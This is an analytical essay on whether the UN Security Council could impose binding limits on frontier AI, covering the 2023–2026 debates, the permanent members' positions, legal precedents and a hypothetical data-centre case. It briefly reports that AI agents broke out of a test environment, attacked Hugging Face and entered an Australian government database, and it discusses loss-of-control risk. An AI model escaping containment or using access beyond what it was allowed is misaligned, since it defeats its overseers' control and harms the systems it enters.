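A treaty cannot bind a state that refuses to join, and export controls last only while the exporting governments want them. A Security Council decision would bind every UN member, including those that refuse to join a treaty, until the Council repealed it. The Council has discussed AI since July 2023, but by early December 2026 it had adopted no decision limiting how states or companies develop it.

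### Meetings without decisions, 2023–2026

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Members also held informal Arria-formula meetings, which any member can host but which cannot adopt anything. On 24 September 2025 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired a high-level debate. Its aims included discussing the Council's own role in reducing AI's risks, according to the summary accompanying the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*. Members disagreed about whether to govern AI centrally or through national rules, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

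On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, which was leaving the Council, issued a joint statement on AI with the support of France, Denmark and Greece. The four promised to "remain seized" of what AI means for the Council's mandate, meaning they would keep the subject under review, but took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center, an American research organisation, attributes the careful wording to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. Eleven of the Council's fifteen members did not sign, so the statement was not an act of the Council.

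The Council took up AI more often in the autumn of 2026, but this produced no binding rule. It held an informal dialogue on 2 September about using AI in conflict prevention, a meeting on the most advanced systems on 23 September, and a debate on 29 October that covered AI at sea. A new informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), and a further debate followed on 24 November.

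### The session of 23 September 2026

France held the Council's presidency in September and called the first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including possible loss of human control. That summer, AI agents built by the American company OpenAI had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also entered a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

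The permanent members can each block a binding resolution, so their positions matter most. The table draws on Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting and on Hürriyet Daily News (2026). The last column is inferred from what each government said.

| Permanent member | What its representative said | Room left for a binding resolution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Each country should legislate for itself; no global regulator | Perhaps a duty to pass national laws, and nothing stronger |
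| China | Wants better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation | Some, if the rules do not restrict its access to technology |
| France | States should write common rules within the UN and create a global mechanism | The most of the five |
| United Kingdom | Governments must make AI safe and companies transparent | Some, though Britain also plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 |
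| Russia | States should decide on controls nationally, and talks should proceed by consensus between governments | Little |

The American speaker, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, said that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. The rejection covers today's systems as well as future ones, because President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that "superintelligence" should replace "artificial intelligence" as the name for the whole technology, as MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports. Kratsios also told the Council that "this body and others like it" should share best practices and help countries build their own expertise, according to The Indian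 Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

The invited speakers asked for more than that, but not for an order. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and international agreements to make AI safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also called for licensing frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for common standards for measuring what systems can do and how dangerous they are, and for fast reporting of incidents.

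According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued that AI misuse and loss of control are serious enough to be questions for the Council. He proposed common testing standards, ways for states to verify each other's commitments, and "narrow" agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

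Amodei's proposal starts where the legal problem is smallest, because an agreement that every country supports leaves no holdouts. Resolution 1540 also already contains much of the ban. It obliges all states to prohibit private persons from making biological weapons or helping others make them, whatever tools they use. It does not require states to make AI companies test whether their models could help someone make such weapons, or block answers that would, but a new resolution could add that duty.

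### The debate of 24 November 2026

Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, chaired the November debate, in which 85 member states took part, according to Báo Mới's *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát triển, sử dụng công nghệ mới* (2026). The debate was about technology and conflict resolution, so much of it dealt with drones, autonomous weapons and disinformation. Rinkēvičs called for independent evaluation of models, for developers to test them before release, and for governments to share information about incidents, according to the Latvian news site Mixnews.

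António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went furthest, asking for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of verifying risks, and a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also told the Council that it had a "special duty" to stop competition over technology from destabilising peace. A secretary-general can bring a danger to the Council's attention under Article 99 of the Charter but has no vote there.

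China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing technology worldwide. He defended every country's right to peaceful technology and, in the words of Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), warned against "erecting technological barriers". Export controls on chips are the most obvious such barrier, so China supports UN rules in principle but opposes the measure that would put the most pressure on a state that refused them.

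ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reports that India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, said the use of new technology in conflicts must respect sovereignty and called its misuse by terrorists and other non-state actors "a matter of grave concern". India raised the same two concerns while resolution 1540 was being negotiated, and later passed the laws that the resolution required.

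The debates may have a legal effect even without a decision. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that governments help to form customary law when they repeat ideas such as "meaningful human control" in the Council and elsewhere. That law might eventually bind states that never signed a treaty. But "human control" is too vague to forbid a particular training run, and a state could later cite an objection like Kratsios's to show that it never accepted the custom.

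### Could AI be a threat to the peace?

To give orders under Chapter VII, the Council would first have to find under Article 39 that some AI activity threatens the peace. The New York University researchers call the link between AI and Article 39 "underdeveloped" and list it among the gaps in the Council's work.

Precedent helps the case for finding that AI threatens international peace and security. In resolution 1540 the Council treated a type of activity as the threat, without naming a state. In September 2014 it found that the extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security, although no government had caused or wanted the outbreak. An AI system that escaped its makers' control would be more like an epidemic than an invasion, and the Ebola resolution shows that the Council can address that kind of danger. However, that resolution contained appeals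 and no Chapter VII orders, so it is a precedent for finding a threat but not for imposing binding measures in response.

The incidents of 2026 also crossed borders. An American company's agent entered an Australian government database without either government intending it. France gave a second reason in September, that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. The Council already treats the spread of biological and chemical weapons as a threat to the peace, so it would have to go only one step further to accept this argument.

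Opponents can answer that the known intrusions reached computers and files, which police and national regulators can handle. The worst danger, loss of control, is a forecast. Bengio told the Council in 2025 that states should plan for it even if the probability is small. That is good advice for a government but a weak reason to issue compulsory orders to 193 of them. Clément Delangue, whose company was the target in July, warned the Council in September against decisions driven by fear.

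The other difficulty is that AI is a general-purpose technology, so a finding that "frontier AI" threatens the peace would put most of an industry under the Council's authority. Many governments resist that kind of expansion. In December 2021 twelve members supported a draft resolution on climate change and security that would have imposed no obligations, but Russia vetoed it and India voted against it. India argued that the subject belonged in the UN's climate negotiations, where every state has a voice. The General Assembly now has its own scientific panel and annual dialogue on AI, so governments could similarly argue that AI belongs there.

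The case for finding a threat is therefore strong for narrow activities and weak for AI as a whole. The Council could readily find a threat in AI systems that help private groups make biological weapons. It could also defend such a finding for training runs that exceed a stated size and lack independent testing, if a trusted technical body had first explained why they are dangerous. The UN panel is the most likely body to provide that explanation. It reported on the July incident just as the General Assembly opened, and its reports could do for AI what inspectors' reports did in the Iranian case.

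### Duties, inspectors and votes

A duty to keep AI "safe" would be nearly impossible to enforce, because no state could be shown to have broken it. A limit measured in computing operations is precise, but it goes out of date as algorithms improve, so the Council would have to keep renegotiating it.

The Council could avoid this by ordering states to follow limits that a technical agency sets and updates, much as it ordered Syria to comply with the OPCW's decisions. But Syria was joining the OPCW's treaty, while a state that refused to join an AI regime would have to obey an agency in which it had no vote. Many governments would repeat the Philippines' 2004 complaint that those who are bound should be heard.

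Someone must also check compliance. The UN's scientific panel can assess evidence but cannot inspect sites, and the Council's new expert group is informal. The New York University researchers doubt that the permanent members would agree to create a dedicated AI body. The Council has created an inspectorate before. In 1991, six years before the OPCW existed, it set up a commission to find Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, but that commission worked in a defeated country under heavy sanctions. An AI inspectorate would also need software and hardware to verify AI agreements, which Bengio told the Council in 2025 were still in development.

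Even if a resolution had all of this, any permanent member could still veto it. The Council therefore cannot bind a permanent member against its will, or a state that a permanent member chooses to protect. This is a tighter limit for AI than it was for nuclear weapons after 1970, because the two governments best placed to break an AI regime, the United States and China, both have a veto. A country that hosted a large American or Chinese data centre might well be protected too. The Council could bind a holdout only if every permanent member worried more about its programme than they valued its friendship. North Korea met that condition in 2006 and 2017, but no longer did by 2022.

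### A general order or a targeted one

The Council has two models for a binding resolution on AI. Following resolution 1540, it could order every state to regulate private developers, for instance by licensing large training runs and requiring developers to test their models, secure them against theft and report incidents. Following its resolutions on North Korea and Iran, it could wait until an agency or a government reported a particular state's activity and then order that state to stop it.

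The general model is closer to what the permanent members said in September. Kratsios wants each country to legislate for itself, and Russia wants states to decide on controls nationally. Under a resolution like 1540, parliaments would still write the laws, but the Council would require them to do so. Washington might refuse even that, because it rejected new global structures of any kind, although a committee that only read national reports would be a small one.

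Resolution 1540 (2004) defines a non-state actor to exclude anyone acting under a state's lawful authority. That works for weapons because hardly any government licenses private firms to build them for themselves. But an AI company with a government licence is arguably acting under lawful authority, so if an AI resolution copied the definition, a state could exempt all its developers by licensing them, which the resolution would call for. The AI resolution would have to cover an activity, such as training above a certain size, regardless of who carries it out. The Council did something like this in resolution 1540's paragraph on export controls and physical security.

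Targeted orders can reach a government's own programme, but they are slow. The Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran ten months after the IAEA reported the case, long enough to complete three ninety-day training runs. Unlike uranium, a finished model can be copied onto a few disks, and no inspector could confirm that a government had deleted every copy. Targeted orders would therefore work better on chips and buildings, which inspectors can count, than on models.

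Any UN member can bring a dangerous situation to the Council, so a treaty agency does not have to refer the case. A referral mainly supplies evidence. Satellites and electricity records can show that a data centre exists but not what it is computing. Without inspectors, the Council would therefore have to rely on national intelligence, which its members have distrusted since the Iraq war of 2003.

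### One data centre under each route

Suppose that Ruritania, an imaginary country, belongs to the UN and that a company there runs 13,000 Nvidia H100 chips with the government's approval. By Scher and colleagues' figures, these chips could exceed the training cap in their 2025 draft treaty in less than a day.

Suppose also that a treaty like that draft is in force, the United States and China have joined it, and no permanent member protects Ruritania. The table gives the legal result for each position Ruritania could be in. Taiwan is in the last row because the treaty would need to cover its chip factories.

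| Situation | Source of the duty | Who is bound | Who may inspect | If the government refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruritania never joined | The treaty | Only the parties, which must not sell it chips | Nobody, unless Ruritania invites them | It loses supplies but has broken no rule |
| Ruritania never joined | A general resolution on private developers | Ruritania, which must regulate the company | Its own regulator; a Council committee reads reports | It breaches the Charter, but any penalty needs a new decision |
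| Ruritania never joined | A targeted resolution | Ruritania, which must stop; all UN members, which must apply any sanctions | Whichever body the Council names | Sanctions, and force only if the Council authorises it |
| Ruritania has given notice | The treaty | Ruritania, in full, including its duty to give up its chips | The treaty's inspectors, for twelve months | A breach for which it stays responsible after leaving |
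| Its notice has expired | A targeted resolution | Ruritania, which must keep to the terms the Council copies from the treaty | The treaty's inspectors, if the Council gives them access | As for a state that never joined |
| Ruritania is a party in breach | The treaty | Ruritania, in full | The treaty's inspectors, including at short notice | The other parties cut off supplies and go to the Council |
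| Ruritania is a party in breach | A targeted resolution | Ruritania, under both the treaty and the Charter | The same inspectors, with any wider access the Council orders | Sanctions, and a duty that outlasts withdrawal |
| Taiwan | Its own written undertaking | Taiwan, as far as it has agreed | The treaty's inspectors, under a separate agreement | The parties can withhold chipmaking machines |

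If Ruritania never joined, the other governments have no legal complaint until the Council acts. They may refuse to sell it chips or rent it computing power, because no state has a general duty to trade with another, though they would have to reconcile a ban with any trade agreements they had signed. They may not bomb the data centre without the Council's authority, even if their own treaty allows it, unless they can show self-defence. Under the general resolution, they have a complaint about the company but not about the government. If Ruritania's defence ministry took over the chips, a resolution limited to private developers would no longer cover them.

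Notice of withdrawal gives the Council a legal opening to act before Ruritania's treaty obligations end. Ruritania must still respect the cap and admit inspectors for twelve months, and in that time the Council can issue an order that will bind it after it leaves the treaty. The order should restate the cap and the inspectors' rights in full, as resolution 1718 did for North Korea. The 2025 draft does not require notice to the Security Council, so a government would have to raise the matter there. Ruritania could also use the twelve months to hide chips.

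A party in breach is legally the easiest to deal with, because inspectors already have a right of entry and the agency can document a refusal. Suspending the cap in response would free everyone to train larger systems, so the other parties would do better to suspend only Ruritania's benefits, which are access to chips and rented computing.

Even so, a finding of breach may achieve little, as Iran's case shows. Ruritania would have no protector in this example, but its guards could still keep inspectors out, and no treaty or Council order gives inspectors a way to force entry.

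### Taiwan

Taiwan dominates advanced chipmaking but is not a member of the UN. The government in Taipei held China's seat until October 1971, when the General Assembly gave it to the government in Beijing. Beijing regards Taiwan as a Chinese province.

Taiwan had ratified the NPT in 1970, and inspections did not stop when it lost the seat. The IAEA continues to apply safeguards there under a December 1971 agreement with Taiwan and the United States. In its reports, the agency refers to "Taiwan, China" and gives conclusions about nuclear material on the island separately from those for the mainland. This worked without settling Taiwan's status because Taipei accepted the inspections, the United States took part as a recognised state, and Beijing tolerated the arrangement.

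The safeguards alone did not keep Taiwan from trying to get the bomb. It worked secretly on plutonium in the 1970s and 1980s, and in 1988 the United States made it shut down the research reactor involved. Washington could insist because it supplied Taiwan's reactor fuel and much of its defence. American companies, in turn, now depend on Taiwanese factories for chips. But those factories need Dutch and American machines, and Taiwan still needs American weapons, so the treaty's members would keep some influence.

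An AI treaty could let Taiwan consent without calling it a state. A Pacific fisheries convention of 2000 lets a "fishing entity" accept its rules in writing, and Taiwan did so. Taiwan also joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a separate customs territory. Taipei would probably be more nervous about AI inspections than about either of these arrangements, because under the 2025 draft Beijing would share control of the body that directs the inspectors, who would visit factories whose processes are valuable trade secrets.

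A Council order would be a poor substitute for Taiwan's consent. Beijing would veto a resolution that addressed Taiwan as a state, and Washington would probably oppose one that treated the island as Beijing's to regulate. Taiwan is not bound by Article 25 in its own right, though it has often acted as if it were. In September 2017 it banned all trade with North Korea, which was more than the Council then required of UN members.

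### A treaty, supply controls and a Council order together

Each instrument would do something the others cannot. A treaty can set out the details, such as the cap, the inspection procedure and a quick way to change both. Supply controls penalize refusal from the first day and require neither the holdout's consent nor a Council vote. A Council order can then extend the treaty's main rules to the few states still outside.

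The order might matter most for countries other than the holdout. Under supply controls alone, a trader in a third country outside the treaty can buy chips and resell them to Ruritania without breaking any international rule. A Council order to all members would make the trader's government responsible for stopping the sale. Enforcement would still vary, as it did with limits on oil sales to North Korea, but the treaty's members could complain of a breach instead of asking for voluntary help.

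The Council should act before anyone knows which states will refuse, for the reason Goldschmidt gave about the NPT. A general order adopted when the treaty came into force could also cover governments' own programmes, which resolution 1540 did not. If the treaty capped every state, including the United States and China, the permanent members would need no exemption, and the Council could apply one rule to all 193 UN members. Russia, Britain and France would have to accept the same cap before voting for the order.

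But the treaty, the controls and the Council all depend on the United States and China. If the United States stayed out, the treaty would lose the leading developer, the controls would lose the main chip designer, and the Council could not act. If China stayed out, it could supply other holdouts and veto orders against them. Combining the three instruments therefore gives much less protection than it appears to, because the event most likely to defeat one would also defeat the others.

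Given the positions governments held in autumn 2026, neither the treaty nor the broad order is available. The United States has refused global controls, and China objects to technological barriers. The two concluded a narrow arrangement on AI incidents in the same week as the September meeting, which suggests that they can agree on limited subjects. The most attainable Council decision is probably an extension of resolution 1540 that requires states to make AI companies guard against misuse for biological weapons. China and India both spoke in November of keeping new technology away from terrorists, and Amodei asked for something close to such an extension. It would not affect Ruritania's data centre unless the company there was helping someone to make a weapon.

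The full combination would also have the least effect on a holdout that already had its chips and could manage without trade. Supply controls would make it slower to replace worn-out equipment, and a Council order would make its conduct unlawful. The Council's only further option would be to authorise force under Article 42, which it has never done to disarm a state that was refusing inspectors.
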